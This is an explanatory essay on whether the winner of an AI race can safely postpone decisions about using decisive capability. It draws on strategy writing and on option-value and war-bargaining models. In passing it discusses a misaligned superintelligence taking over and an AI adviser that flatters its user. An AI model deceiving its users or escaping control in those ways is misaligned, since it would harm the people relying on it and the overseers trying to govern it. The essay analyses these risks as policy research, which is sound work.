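# Can decisions about using decisive AI capability safely wait until after a race is won?

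## What it means to win first and decide later

Some governments, AI companies and writers hold that the first task in AI policy is to build the most powerful systems before a rival does. They would decide afterwards how the winner should use that power, whom it should share it with and who may limit it. They reason that the loser may have no say in the settlement, the arrangement that fixes who holds power after the contest and under what limits. They also argue that drafting rules now takes effort away from the contest that will decide whose rules count.

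Suppose an American AI company is a year ahead of everyone else. Its newest system can find and exploit flaws in the networks that run other countries' air defences, and its engineers think a few more months of work would let them track those countries' missile submarines as well. The chief executive can order that work. The president perhaps can too, under emergency powers, and in practice a dozen employees with the right access can as well. No law, contract or treaty settles which of them may order what, whether the company may refuse the government, or what other states may expect. Officials in the rival capital know roughly what the system can do and have to guess the rest. Everyone involved had planned to settle these questions after winning, but it is far from obvious that they still can, or still would.

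### The terms

A race, in this debate, is a contest between states or companies to be first to build AI far more capable than anyone else's. The usual finish line is superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. It is not certain that China is racing toward it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* points out that China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, mentions neither superintelligence nor artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks). The heads of several Chinese AI companies do, however, talk of building AGI.

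The order of arrival matters so much because the winner might gain a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in *Superintelligence* (2014) and defined it as "a level of technological and other advantages" sufficient for "complete world domination". In practice, this means a lead large enough for its holder to impose its preferred outcomes on all others and to keep doing so. How large a lead that takes depends on the opposition. As the EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry observes, a technology that would have let its holder conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now. Domination may also be much harder than destruction, because the holder may also have to be safe from every present and future attack. The United States and Russia can each destroy the other today, but neither can dictate to the other. Some critics doubt that a lead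 in AI could ever be enough for world domination.

Deferral means leaving a decision about the use, sharing or limits of power until after victory, whether by choice or by neglect. Five kinds of decision are open to it:

- The use of force against rivals: whether the leader may disable another state's weapons, data centres or government, on what evidence, and on whose order.
- Guarantees to other states: whether those who lost the race, allies included, receive a promise that the leader will not threaten their survival, and what stands behind the promise.
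- Checks on the leader's own government or company: whether a legislature, a court or a board must consent before one person can put the system to use, and whether anyone can remove that person.
- The division of the gains: who receives the income, the medicines and the technology, and on what terms.
- Choices meant to last for generations, such as the values that developers build into AI systems on which public institutions will depend. The danger here is lock-in, a state of affairs that has become very hard to reverse.

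These decisions have to be made at different times. The chain of command matters from the day the system works, but the division of the gains could stay open for years without much harm. Someone can therefore consistently want to settle some decisions now and leave others for later, and most people who argue for winning first hold some mix of these positions.

### Who argues for securing the lead first

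Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the plainest version of this idea in 2024. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the technological gap in the Gulf War of 1991, which he estimates at twenty to thirty years. The American-led coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, and destroyed over 3,000 Iraqi tanks in a hundred-hour ground war. He expects AI to make even nuclear deterrents vulnerable, through sensors that find submarines, tiny drones that sabotage launchers, and enough interceptors to stop nearly all missiles.

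The United States would "offer a deal to China and other adversaries" once it is clearly going to win. It would promise not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, they would accept safety norms and a ban on spreading the most dangerous capabilities.

Aschenbrenner wants the deal to come late because he thinks an earlier one would collapse. Arms control in the 1980s left each superpower with thousands of warheads, so secretly starting a crash programme would have gained a cheat little. If a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a cheat would gain everything, and each side knows it. He favours waiting because he thinks the alternatives are worse, not because he is indifferent to what follows.

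He also considers how the winner's own government would be constrained. In *IV. The Project*, from the same series, he predicts a government-led effort and defends it partly by arguing that no chief executive or nonprofit board should command what he regards as a weapon. AI companies had promised to do what is necessary when the time comes, but he was not sure that anyone should trust them. He wants "a sane chain of command", expects Congress to be involved to provide checks and balances, and relies on courts, laws and officers who refuse illegal orders. He thus sets out the principle before victory but leaves most of the machinery until later, writing that the details of how the companies and the state would merge, including Congress's role, are "a story for another day".

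Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a related proposal in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* (Corr, 2025) quotes a passage in which he says democracies have to be in a position to "set the terms" on which powerful AI arrives. A coalition of democracies would secure the supply chain for chips, scale up quickly and slow its adversaries' access to both chips and the machines that make them. It would then use military superiority as a threat and a share in AI's benefits as an incentive, until even the most hostile states were better off giving up the competition. The coalition would make this offer to a widening circle of countries while its lead was still growing, so Amodei would settle part of the division of the gains, at least in outline, before anyone had won.

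It is less clear what the losers could count on. Aschenbrenner would guarantee noninterference. Corr, who supports Amodei's strategy, reads it as a way to obtain peace from autocracies and then use the same technology to break their censorship and bring about democratic reform. A government in Beijing that read both texts would find two American plans for victory with nearly opposite promises to the defeated side.

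The US government's position is different. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) describes a "race to achieve global dominance" in AI and calls itself a "roadmap to victory", but victory in the plan mostly means leading in markets and standards. Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem sets the rules and gains the economic and military benefits. David Sacks, one of the plan's three signatories, has described winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack". Another presidential adviser, Sriram Krishnan, dismissed imminent AGI as a distraction, according to Transformer. It would be unfair to read the plan as a bid for world domination that leaves decisions about safe use until later, although the president's demand in the epigraph for "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance is hard to reduce to market share.

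The plan also recommends safeguards: research on interpretability (why a model produces a given output) and on controlling AI systems, government testing of leading models for cyber and weapons risks, and screening of customers who order synthetic DNA. These measures protect against malfunction and misuse by others. None of the plan's headings concerns what the US government itself may do with a decisive lead. This omission is natural for officials who do not expect such a lead, and it defers the decision through neglect.

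Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) is the most developed recent case for a lead. The company wants the United States and its allies to gain a lead of 12 to 24 months over Chinese laboratories by closing gaps in export controls, stopping distillation attacks (the large-scale harvesting of a model's outputs to copy its abilities) and spreading American AI abroad. Anthropic argues that a lead of that size would give democracies "critical breathing room" to set rules and norms. It adds that a close race pushes companies to release models with less testing, and that safety talks with China are most likely to succeed when America is well ahead. But the paper's three recommendations are all ways to lengthen the lead, and none of them binds the party that holds it.

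Anthropic also objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line after which one side has conclusively won, whereas the company expects an ongoing contest for advantage. If the company is right, a plan to decide after winning has no clear point at which to begin. Somebody would have to choose when rule-making takes priority over keeping the lead, and the leader would always have a reason to delay.

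Anthropic's leadership does want some limits before the race is won, mostly on what the leader does at home. Earlier in 2026 Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, called mass surveillance of a country's own population and mass propaganda entirely illegitimate uses of AI, even for democracies. He supported new civil-liberties legislation and perhaps a constitutional amendment. He worried that a drone army might need so few "fingers on the button" that a handful of people could operate it without anyone else's cooperation, and said that branches of government other than the executive might have to share in the oversight. He listed AI companies, presumably including his own, among the actors who might abuse such power. Abroad, he suggested a taboo on the worst uses of AI, including some offensive uses of autonomous weapons, and otherwise expected a dominant coalition to contain autocracies.

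In a 2025 critique for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz complains that advocates of racing mostly stop at the advice to get there first, and he treats Amodei's 2024 essay as the exception. He also separates four claims that are often made together: that AI could give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage, that it would be good for the United States to have it first, that the United States can get it soon enough to make racing worthwhile, and that racing remains the best bet even after rivals react. These claims don't imply that decisions about using the capability safely can wait until the race is won. Someone could accept all four and still want the chain of command and the guarantees to other states in place beforehand. People who doubt that anybody will win outright can also object to what the contestants are leaving undecided.

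### Four conditions for safe deferral

Waiting keeps the choice open only if four conditions hold: (1) the winner can still choose; (2) the winner is still willing to choose well; (3) others let the race finish; and (4) no one does anything irreversible before it does.

The ability to choose later is partly technical, because a government that cannot control its own superintelligence cannot use it. Aschenbrenner himself thinks that the leader may have to pause for six months or so during the most rapid progress to get better assurance of safety. He reckons that a two-year lead would leave time for this but a two-month lead would not. The ability to choose also depends on who controls the system. If a company's chief executive or a faction within the state has taken it over, the legislature that postponed the decision can no longer make it.

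A winner may keep every option and still lose the willingness to use the right one. Here, the winner chooses well if it roughly follows the plan it stated, or would have stated, while the outcome was still uncertain. Aschenbrenner writes that anyone will find it hard to resist "the terrible temptation" to use superintelligence to crush opposition, and he can offer only the hope that the spirit of the American constitution will prevail. Different people may also be in office by then.

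Rivals can also affect whether the race reaches its end. Aschenbrenner expects a limited period before the leader's advantage becomes permanent, when there will be a strong incentive to disable the other side's computing clusters. The deal he would offer late in the race is meant partly to prevent such attacks. But the incentive to attack is strongest just before the outcome is clear, and on his timetable no one will have offered a deal by then. Talk of dominance can do damage even earlier. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a Shanghai meeting in summer 2025 said the opening line of the American plan made life very hard for people in China who argue for safety guardrails.

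Ordinary policy steps can be irreversible. The White House plan encourages companies to release open-weight models, which anyone may download and modify, and Anthropic notes that once a model is released this way, users can remove its safeguards. The plan also tells the Department of Defense that, when it has successfully automated a workflow, it should try to "permanently transition" to the AI version as quickly as practicable. Both policies may be sensible, but they are decisions about how power is shared and used, and officials are making them during the race, as steps toward winning it.

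Meeting one condition can make another harder to meet. A long lead gives the winner more time to choose, but it also gives rivals more reason to intervene. Keeping the lead secret calms rivals for a while but makes domestic checks harder to apply. If each of the four conditions independently had an illustrative 80 per cent chance of holding, all four would hold about 41 per cent of the time.

Such a figure would not settle the matter, because deciding early also depends on certain conditions. Aaron Scher, David Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose that the United States and China lead an agreement to halt dangerous AI development until it can proceed safely, with limits on the scale of training and on some research. Much of their proposal deals with verification, because the parties do not trust each other. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario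 *AI 2027*, would instead let several companies in several countries reach comparable levels, so that no project builds an overwhelming lead. His plan, as described in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, would keep progress reversible by giving each side the means to destroy the other's new computing capacity if the deal breaks down. This could be done through kill switches or by placing data centres in third countries, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. Both proposals depend on two hostile governments accepting, before either has won, the kind of arrangement that Aschenbrenner thinks they would break.

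## Why waiting can be the better choice

Nobody knows yet what a superintelligent system will be able to do, how many countries will have one, or what people will want from it. A settlement written today would rest on guesses about all three, and a bad settlement that lasted could do more harm than waiting for a good one. Economists worked out a precise version of this argument in the 1970s while studying when to build on wild land.

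### What a postponed decision is worth

Suppose the owner of a valley can either develop it now, which is permanent, or leave it wild and decide again in twenty years. She does not know which use people will value more, but she will know more by then. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that leaving such land wild has a value beyond the expected benefits of wilderness, because the owner can still act on what she learns. Claude Henry published the same idea that year. Economists call this extra value quasi-option value, or option value.

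Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restated the result with two periods. An owner who develops now is stuck with development in the second period. An owner who waits gets the better of the two uses in the second period, because by then she knows which one it is. An analyst who ignores the learning would instead take the average future value of each use and credit her with the larger average. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, did just this. The option value is the difference between the two calculations:

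option value = E[max(W, D)] − max(E[W], E[D])

W and D are the later values of wilderness and development, and E is the average over all possible outcomes. The difference is never negative, because picking the better use in each case is at least as good as picking one use for all cases. This is true even if the owner isn't averse to risk. But she should still develop at once if waiting would cost her enough income.

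An OECD text on cost-benefit analysis lists three conditions that make waiting valuable: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. Fisher adds that the ability to postpone a decision and the information gained by waiting are each valuable only because of the other. For example, a landowner who waits to learn more about a valley can't use what she learns if a neighbour builds a road through it in the meantime.

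Arrow and Fisher also assumed that information arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) call this "independent learning" in *Quasi-Option Value*. Some knowledge about AI arrives that way, but much of it may come only from building more capable systems. Anyone who wants to know what superintelligence can do before writing the rules may have to let somebody build something close to it.

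The race differs from the valley in an important way, because an owner who waits leaves the valley as it is, whereas a government that defers the settlement keeps building the system and postpones only the rules. The theory supports delaying whichever step is hardest to undo, which could be building superintelligence rather than deciding how to use it. An argument for deferral based on the theory therefore has to show that an early settlement would be hard to reverse. A rule that the president must consult Congress would not meet that condition, unlike a world constitution that nobody could amend.

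### How likely the choice must be to survive

Suppose there are two possible settlements. The right one is worth 100 and the wrong one 40. A government that chose today would have a 60 per cent chance of being right, so deciding now is worth 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 40 = 76. If it could wait until it knew the answer, and was certain to still have the choice, it would get 100. The option value of waiting is therefore 24.

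But the government may lose the choice during the race. Suppose it keeps the choice with probability q and otherwise ends up with something worth 20, such as rule by whichever faction controls the system. Waiting is then worth 100q + 20(1 − q), or 20 + 80q, which is more than the 76 from deciding now when q exceeds 0.70. A government that saw a one-in-three chance of losing the choice should decide now, even though it would pick the wrong settlement 40 per cent of the time.

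An early decision can fail too. If it holds with probability b and otherwise also yields 20, deciding now is worth 20 + 56b, and waiting is better when q exceeds 0.7b. The last column of the table assumes that waiting leads to the right settlement only 80 per cent of the time.

| Chance that an early decision holds (b) | Value of deciding now | Waiting wins if q exceeds | The same, if waiting is right 80% of the time |
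|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 76 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| 0.8 | 64.8 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 48 | 0.35 | 0.41 |

If the government learned nothing by waiting, the threshold would be b, so waiting would be better only if the choice were more likely to survive than the early decision. Changing the figure of 20 for the bad outcome has only a moderate effect on the threshold. In the basic case, the threshold is 0.76b if the figure is 0 and 0.60b if it is 40.

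Aschenbrenner's argument for a late deal is that rivals would cheat on anything they signed earlier, which amounts to claiming that b, the chance that an early agreement holds, is low. A low b could justify waiting even if the choice is unlikely to survive. For example, if the four conditions for safe deferral each had an independent 80 per cent chance of holding, q, the chance that the choice survives, would be about 0.41, and waiting would still be better if b were below about 0.59.

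Deciding early and waiting therefore both depend on the winner keeping its commitments. A winner strong enough to break an early agreement is also strong enough to ignore the plans it made for after the race. Even if early promises are fragile, waiting is better in this example only if the chance that a postponed choice survives is more than 70 per cent of the chance that an early promise does.

### Deciding for now

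A government can also adopt its best guess and set a date for revising it. Suppose this provisional settlement holds until that date with probability b. If it holds, the parties carry out the revision and find the right settlement with probability s; otherwise they keep the provisional one. The expected value of this approach is 20 + b(56 + 24s). If b is 0.8 and s is 0.5, that is 74.4, compared with 64.8 for a permanent settlement, and waiting would be better than the provisional settlement only if q exceeded 0.68.

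People may put less effort into defending an arrangement they expect to change, which would make it less likely to hold. In this example, the provisional settlement would remain a better choice than a permanent one unless its chance of holding fell from 80 per cent to below about 66 per cent.

States often make agreements of this kind. In *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, the political scientist Barbara Koremenos built a formal model of states that don't know how an agreement will divide the gains but learn this through experience with it. The more uncertain they are, the more they want a limited term and a renegotiation. Her later article *Contracting around International Uncertainty* tested related predictions on a random sample of international agreements and found strong support for them. States use fixed terms more when uncertainty is greater and when they are more averse to risk.

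Postponing part of a settlement can also keep a coalition together. Partners who agree on beating a rival may disagree about what each should get afterwards. If they must settle that first, some may hold out for more, leave, or look for a better offer from the other side. An early quarrel over AI could hurt the United States, which relies on the Dutch company ASML and the Taiwanese company TSMC for parts of the chip supply chain that nobody else can currently provide.

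Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites, is an example of postponement that worked. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes its history. The United States had the technology and wanted a quick success in the space race, while the Europeans wanted a say. In 1964, they and several other countries signed interim agreements that gave the United States 60.1 per cent of the votes, though important decisions needed some support from its partners. In return, the United States promised to renegotiate. The first satellite was launched in 1965, and the network covered every continent by 1969, when talks on the definitive agreements began. These agreements took effect in 1973. They capped the American share at 40 per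 cent and ended an American company's management of the system.

The United States kept its promise, but it helped that everyone had expected its technological lead to shrink. That expectation let the Europeans count on a stronger bargaining position later, and it led American negotiators to try to make the interim period as long as possible. Forethought points out that the United States may be less willing to trade away later influence if its dominance in AI grows over time. The junior partners in an AI coalition would then be in their weakest position when the revision was due.

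A state that expects to grow stronger also has reason to resist a binding interim deal. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* argues that such a state gives something up whenever it accepts terms that make an agreement harder to leave. The leader in an AI race would probably want an interim deal that was easy to leave, while its partners would want one that was hard to leave.

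### Asking superintelligence for advice

Waiting usually brings somewhat better evidence, and in this case it might also bring a far better adviser, an aligned superintelligence. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse present the sceptics' argument for waiting so that they can answer it. Sceptics argue that many of the hardest problems will arise only after superintelligence exists. If the system is badly misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend, it will take over and nobody's plans for the other problems will matter. If it is aligned, people can use it to solve them. The sceptics conclude that alignment is the only problem that needs work now.

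MacAskill and Moorhouse accept part of this argument. If AI will soon transform drug discovery, extra years of searching for drug candidates by hand will achieve little. They also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology, which they expect to come late, although they would like a few people to develop expertise in it. Many decisions about how to divide the gains also seem able to wait, since it would be odd to fix each country's share of medicines that nobody has invented.

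Other problems would come too early for the adviser to help. A faction could use AI of intermediate ability to seize a government or a company, and it would then control the superintelligence that was supposed to restore the balance of power. Treaties and new institutions can take years to negotiate, and superintelligence might not speed this up much because people would still have to agree. Some opportunities may also disappear during the race.

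The quality of the advice also depends on earlier decisions. An AI adviser could flatter its user or challenge them, and it could help a politician pursue narrow self-interest or refuse. Developers have to decide, for example, what a system meant to obey both the president and the constitution should do when the two conflict. Somebody also has to decide who gets access to the adviser. If only the winner's inner circle has it, better advice makes that circle more powerful. Leaders might not listen anyway. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that officials already choose human advisers partly for loyalty and ideology.

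Even a perfect adviser would mostly help with ignorance, but much of the settlement involves conflicting interests. More information can only help the owner of the valley, whereas learning who has won can destroy a bargain that two rivals both wanted. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the United States and China should each prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of having everything. If the benefit of resources grew with their square root, the guaranteed share would be worth about 45 per cent as much as having everything, and the gamble only 20 per cent. But once one side has won, it has little reason to share. The rivals would therefore gain by learning what the technology can do before they learned who would control it, but in a race they may learn both at about the same time.

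How long to wait depends on how fast people learn. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, models the related question of when to launch superintelligence, counting only the interests of people alive today. Waiting allows more safety work, but people go on dying of disease and old age in the meantime. The case for an early launch is stronger if safety progress is very fast, because a short wait is enough, or very slow, because a long wait achieves little. The best delay in the model is usually less than ten years. For many settings of the model, developers should move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before full deployment, although Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. Such a pause would be a good time to work out parts of the settlement, if the people in charge of the pause were willing.

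### The long reflection and viatopia

Some people would postpone much larger questions, such as what kind of civilisation people should eventually build. MacAskill and another philosopher, Toby Ord, have promoted a "long reflection", a stable period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and can debate what a good future would be. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill proposes the broader goal of a viatopia, a halfway stage from which a society is likely to reach one of the best futures open to it, even though nobody yet knows what that future would be. The long reflection is one form a viatopia could take.

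MacAskill compares society to a teenager who does not know what to do in life but knows that a good education will keep their options open. Society could aim for things useful in almost any future, such as material abundance, scientific knowledge, a very low risk of catastrophe and the ability to avoid war. He rejects detailed utopias because earlier generations were confident about theirs and were wrong. He also doubts that solving the most urgent problems one at a time will be enough, because the transition to superintelligence will bring many huge problems at once and people will need a way to rank them.

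This is a strong argument against fixing humanity's final values early, but it gives little support to a race without rules. MacAskill's provisional list includes keeping many different futures possible, and enough stability that nobody can easily overturn the institutions that keep them possible. Those institutions would have to constrain the winner, so someone would have to set them up before the winner could refuse them. A small example from MacAskill and Moorhouse is an agreement that nobody may send probes to settle other star systems, at least for now. It would leave time to decide, with the help of superintelligence, how to divide those systems, but only if states accepted it before the first launch. They also suggest rules on space resources that would take effect only once an intelligence explosion (a very rapid, AI-driven acceleration of progress) had begun.

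MacAskill has applied the idea of a provisional decision to AI. His draft treaty in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) would create an American-led coalition to build AGI under interim terms. Definitive terms would replace these within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, but some decisions, such as which values to build into the system, would need a two-thirds majority. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that the first AGI project could grow into a world government, and that without a time limit its founders might unintentionally write a permanent constitution.

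In *Idea: the intelligence explosion convention*, MacAskill (2026) proposes fixing even less in advance. When a panel of experts confirmed that AI had crossed an agreed threshold, the United States would pause frontier development for a month and call an international convention. The delegates could use advanced AI to help them deliberate. But a month is very short compared with the about four years Intelsat's members needed to negotiate their definitive agreements and bring them into force.

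### Options for the winner and options for everyone

Two 2026 strategies from RAND, an American nonprofit research organisation, apply similar reasoning to US policy. According to Clark's summary in *Import AI 473* (2026), the "Freedom of Action" strategy starts from five unknowns: how close AI is to becoming too dangerous, whether humans and AI can coexist stably, whether states can agree on restraint, whether anyone can gain a decisive strategic advantage, and whether a state can suppress other states' AI programmes. Different answers would favour very different strategies, from American dominance to joint development with China to a verified global halt.

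RAND recommends that the United States keep several of these strategies available instead of betting on one now. This would require spending on better knowledge of AI systems and computing power at home and abroad, technology to verify possible agreements, emergency plans, and research on AI safety. Deferring the decision deliberately therefore takes more work than neglecting it, since a government cannot choose a verified halt later if nobody has developed a way to verify it. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks current American policy mostly resembles acceleration, a different strategy on RAND's list. He compares it to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on seatbelts, headlights or brakes.

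The other strategy assumes less about how the race will go. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the AI ecosystem more resilient and developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, rather than trying to win the race or slow it down. They draw on the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. A country that expects to survive a rival's breakthrough has less reason to attack first, so the strategy could make others more likely to let the race finish.

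Both strategies are meant to preserve options for American decision-makers, while viatopia is meant to preserve them for humanity. *AI 2040*, by Larsen, Dean, Halstead and colleagues, is the full version of Kokotajlo's plan for keeping rivals level. It is meant to spread options among the contestants by delaying superintelligence until 2040 and publishing all AI research. These aims can conflict, because a long American lead gives American decision-makers more time to choose but may leave everyone else with no choice.

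The conflict also appears in the worked example, where q was the chance that one government could still choose. Suppose instead that the winner of the race decides alone and leaves every other state with 20. Each state's q is then its own chance of winning, and these chances cannot add up to more than 100 per cent. If an early agreement were certain to hold, waiting would be better only for a state with more than a 70 per cent chance of winning. At most one state can have such a chance, so all the others should want to settle now. If the agreement had only an even chance of holding, the threshold would fall to 35 per cent, and two evenly matched rivals would both prefer to race.

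A leader could make waiting acceptable to its rivals by improving what the loser gets. If each of two evenly matched rivals could count on 60 instead of 20 after losing, waiting would be worth 80 to each, more than the 76 each would get from a firm early agreement. But the leader would have to promise the 60 before the race ended, and its rivals would have to believe the promise.

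## Why promises fail when power is about to shift

The rivals in that example have good reason to doubt the promise. After the race, the winner could leave the loser with 60 or with 20, and the loser could do little about it. The winner would gladly have bound itself beforehand to leave 60, since a loser who expects 60 has less reason to disrupt the race. This is a commitment problem, in which a party would gain from binding itself now but can't, and others don't believe its promise because it will have reason to break it later. Political scientists and economists have worked out fairly precisely when such a problem leads to a fight.

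### Why informed rivals should usually settle

Suppose two states dispute a prize, such as a territory, that yields 1 a year for ever. Each values a benefit next year at 90 per cent of the same benefit now, so the whole stream is worth 10 today. Each has an even chance of winning a war for the whole prize, and each would lose 1 by fighting, whoever won. War is then worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 to each side. An even split would give each side 5, and both would do better than war under any permanent division that gives each more than 40 per cent of the prize.

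In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) argued that because both sides lose something by fighting, an explanation of war has to show why they could not agree on a division that both preferred. He argued that most accounts leave this out. The lack of a world government to stop states from fighting is not enough to explain it, and neither is one state's expectation of gain. Fearon accepted that leaders may be irrational, or may let others bear the losses, but he wanted to know why rational states would ever fight.

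One answer is that they disagree about who would win and cannot safely share what they know. In 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty. Japan had no way to prove its strength without revealing how it planned to win. AI could produce similar disagreements. Delaney points out in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* that satellites can show roughly how large a rival's data centre is but not what runs inside it.

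Better intelligence or more openness might solve that problem. The commitment problem, Fearon's other main answer, remains even when both sides know everything about each other.

### How a coming decline removes the bargain

Now suppose one of the two states is about to become weaker. Its chance of winning a war is p today and p − D from the next period on, so D is the size of the power shift. The discount factor d is the value today of a benefit of 1 next period, and c is what a war would cost the declining state.

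A prize that yields 1 per period for ever is worth 1/(1 − d) today, so fighting now is worth

p/(1 − d) − c

If the declining state waits, the rising state can demand a new division next period. It will offer just enough to make fighting pointless, which is what the declining state could expect from a war at its new, worse odds: (p − D)/(1 − d) − c. The rising state can try to make up for this in advance, but it cannot hand over more than the entire prize for the first period. At best, then, waiting is worth

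1 + d[(p − D)/(1 − d) − c]

The declining state fights if the first amount is larger than the second. Collecting the terms gives the condition

dD/(1 − d) > (1 − p) + (1 − d)c

The left side is what the declining state loses in later periods because its odds have worsened. On the right, 1 − p is the most that a first-period gift can add to the share it would expect from fighting. The last term is the gain from avoiding war, which is small because the rising state takes most of that gain in the next round of bargaining. This is the same inequality as Fearon's, which he wrote in terms of the rising state's chances.

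With p = 0.5, d = 0.9 and c = 1, a shift of 0.4 gives 3.6 on the left and 0.6 on the right, so war follows. Fighting is worth 4 and waiting only 1, because next year the declining state will have a one-in-ten chance of winning and would rather surrender the whole prize than fight for it. A shift of 0.05 gives 0.45 against 0.6. Waiting is then worth 4.15, and peace holds. The dividing line is a shift of about 0.067. (For shifts above 0.4 the formula has to count the state's future share as zero rather than less, since it can always give in, but the result is still war.)

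Even the rising state would do better with a deal than with this war. If it gave up the whole prize this year and a third of it every year afterwards, the declining state would get 4, the same as it expects from fighting. The rising state would get 6, compared with 4 from a war. The rising state would sign such an agreement today, but from next year it could take back the third without a fight, and both sides know that it would.

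Fearon stressed that the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, not necessarily because it expects an invasion. Before the First World War, German leaders worried that a stronger Russia would press harder in the Balkans and weaken Austria-Hungary. Russia might have wished to promise restraint there, but Fearon thought such a promise too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing. He did not claim that this fear alone caused the war. German leaders seem to have hoped that Russia would back down, and he cited Jack Levy's view that preventive motives are rarely sufficient.

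### How much depends on the assumptions

The derivation assumes that each state acts as a single decision-maker, neither averse to risk nor attracted to it. It also assumes that war settles the dispute permanently, no outsider enforces agreements, power shifts on schedule whatever the two sides do, and the rising state makes take-it-or-leave-it demands.

That last assumption affects the threshold considerably. If the declining state could set the terms every period, and the rising state would also lose 1 from a war, war would become unavoidable only above a shift of about 0.27. Between 0.067 and 0.27, peace depends on who sets the terms. Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, derived the general version of the stricter test. He compared the shift from one period to the next in what one side can secure by force with the bargaining surplus, which is the total to be divided minus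 what each side could secure alone. If the shift is larger than the surplus, no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace.

The losses from war matter too. Fearon's version treats them as a one-time loss, which a very patient state hardly notices against an endless future. With d = 0.99, a shift of about half a percentage point would be enough for war in the example, which is hard to believe. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, assumed instead that war destroys a fixed fraction of the prize. If war destroyed a fifth of it, patient states would fight over shifts larger than 25 percentage points. If it destroyed half or more, no shift could make fighting worthwhile. A nuclear war would presumably destroy at least half, while an untraceable cyberattack might destroy very little.

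The speed of the shift may matter most. Suppose the same fall of 0.4 came in eight yearly steps of 0.05. At each step the rising state could offer the declining state enough to keep the peace for another year, so there would be no war. It would have to leave the declining state 85 per cent of the prize in the first year, then a little less each year, down to 50 per cent in the eighth. After that the rising state could take everything. A gradual shift thus prevents the war but doesn't protect the declining state's eventual share, and the absence of an attack would not show that the settlement had stayed open.

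In his 2004 article, Powell repeated an earlier judgment that differences in economic growth usually change military power too slowly to cause war by this route. He added that it is very hard to find realistic numbers for such simple models. Anyone who applies the theory to AI therefore has to claim that AI would shift power much faster than ordinary growth does.

### Concessions that strengthen the other side

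In the example, the shift in power comes from outside the bargain, but an agreement can also cause one. In *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, Fearon (1996) studied two states that bargain over territory when holding more of it now makes a state more likely to win a later war. He found that the weaker state keeps conceding territory little by little, even though each concession leads to further demands, as long as small transfers cause only small changes in military strength.

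When one state cedes territory to another in small pieces, the final division depends on how much strength each piece adds. If extra territory helps only a little in war, the two states approach a stable division from almost any starting point. If it helps a lot, the larger state can absorb nearly all of the smaller one without a battle. War becomes possible when one small concession causes a jump in strength, as ceding a mountain pass or a river crossing might. Powell showed in 2006 that the jump has to be fairly large if war destroys a fixed fraction of what is at stake.

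Finland faced a choice of this kind in 1939, when Stalin wanted tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland that he apparently considered necessary for defending Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they believed he would use the islands to press for more, and the Winter War followed.

Computing power resembles such territory, since it is valuable in itself and also helps its owner build stronger systems. A country that accepted a cap on its chips in return for a share of the leader's medicines would be weaker in the next negotiation. If capability grows smoothly with computing power, Fearon's result suggests that there would be a series of concessions and no war. If AI research speeds up sharply beyond some threshold, the last concession before it could be the one worth fighting over, but nobody may know where the threshold lies until someone has crossed it.

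### Promises made while weak

The same problem occurs within countries. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) asked why nineteenth-century elites gave the vote to people who were likely to tax them. In their model, a rich elite rules a poor majority that can overthrow it only in occasional years of crisis. In those years the elite can tax itself and give the majority the money. But everyone expects the payments to stop once the danger has passed, and one year's money may not be enough to persuade the majority not to revolt. Extending the vote solves this because it lets the majority set taxes after the crisis.

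If crises are frequent enough, the elite can keep its power and pay, because it will have to pay again when the next threat comes. Acemoglu and Robinson used this to explain why Germany, which had the largest left-wing party in Europe, built a welfare state while its old elite stayed in control. In Britain the unrest came in bursts, and the elite conceded votes. When the prime minister, Earl Grey, introduced electoral reform in 1831, he said his principle was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Acemoglu and Robinson thought changing values, competition between parties and pressure from the middle class had also contributed to extending the vote, but that fear of revolution was the main cause in the European countries they studied.

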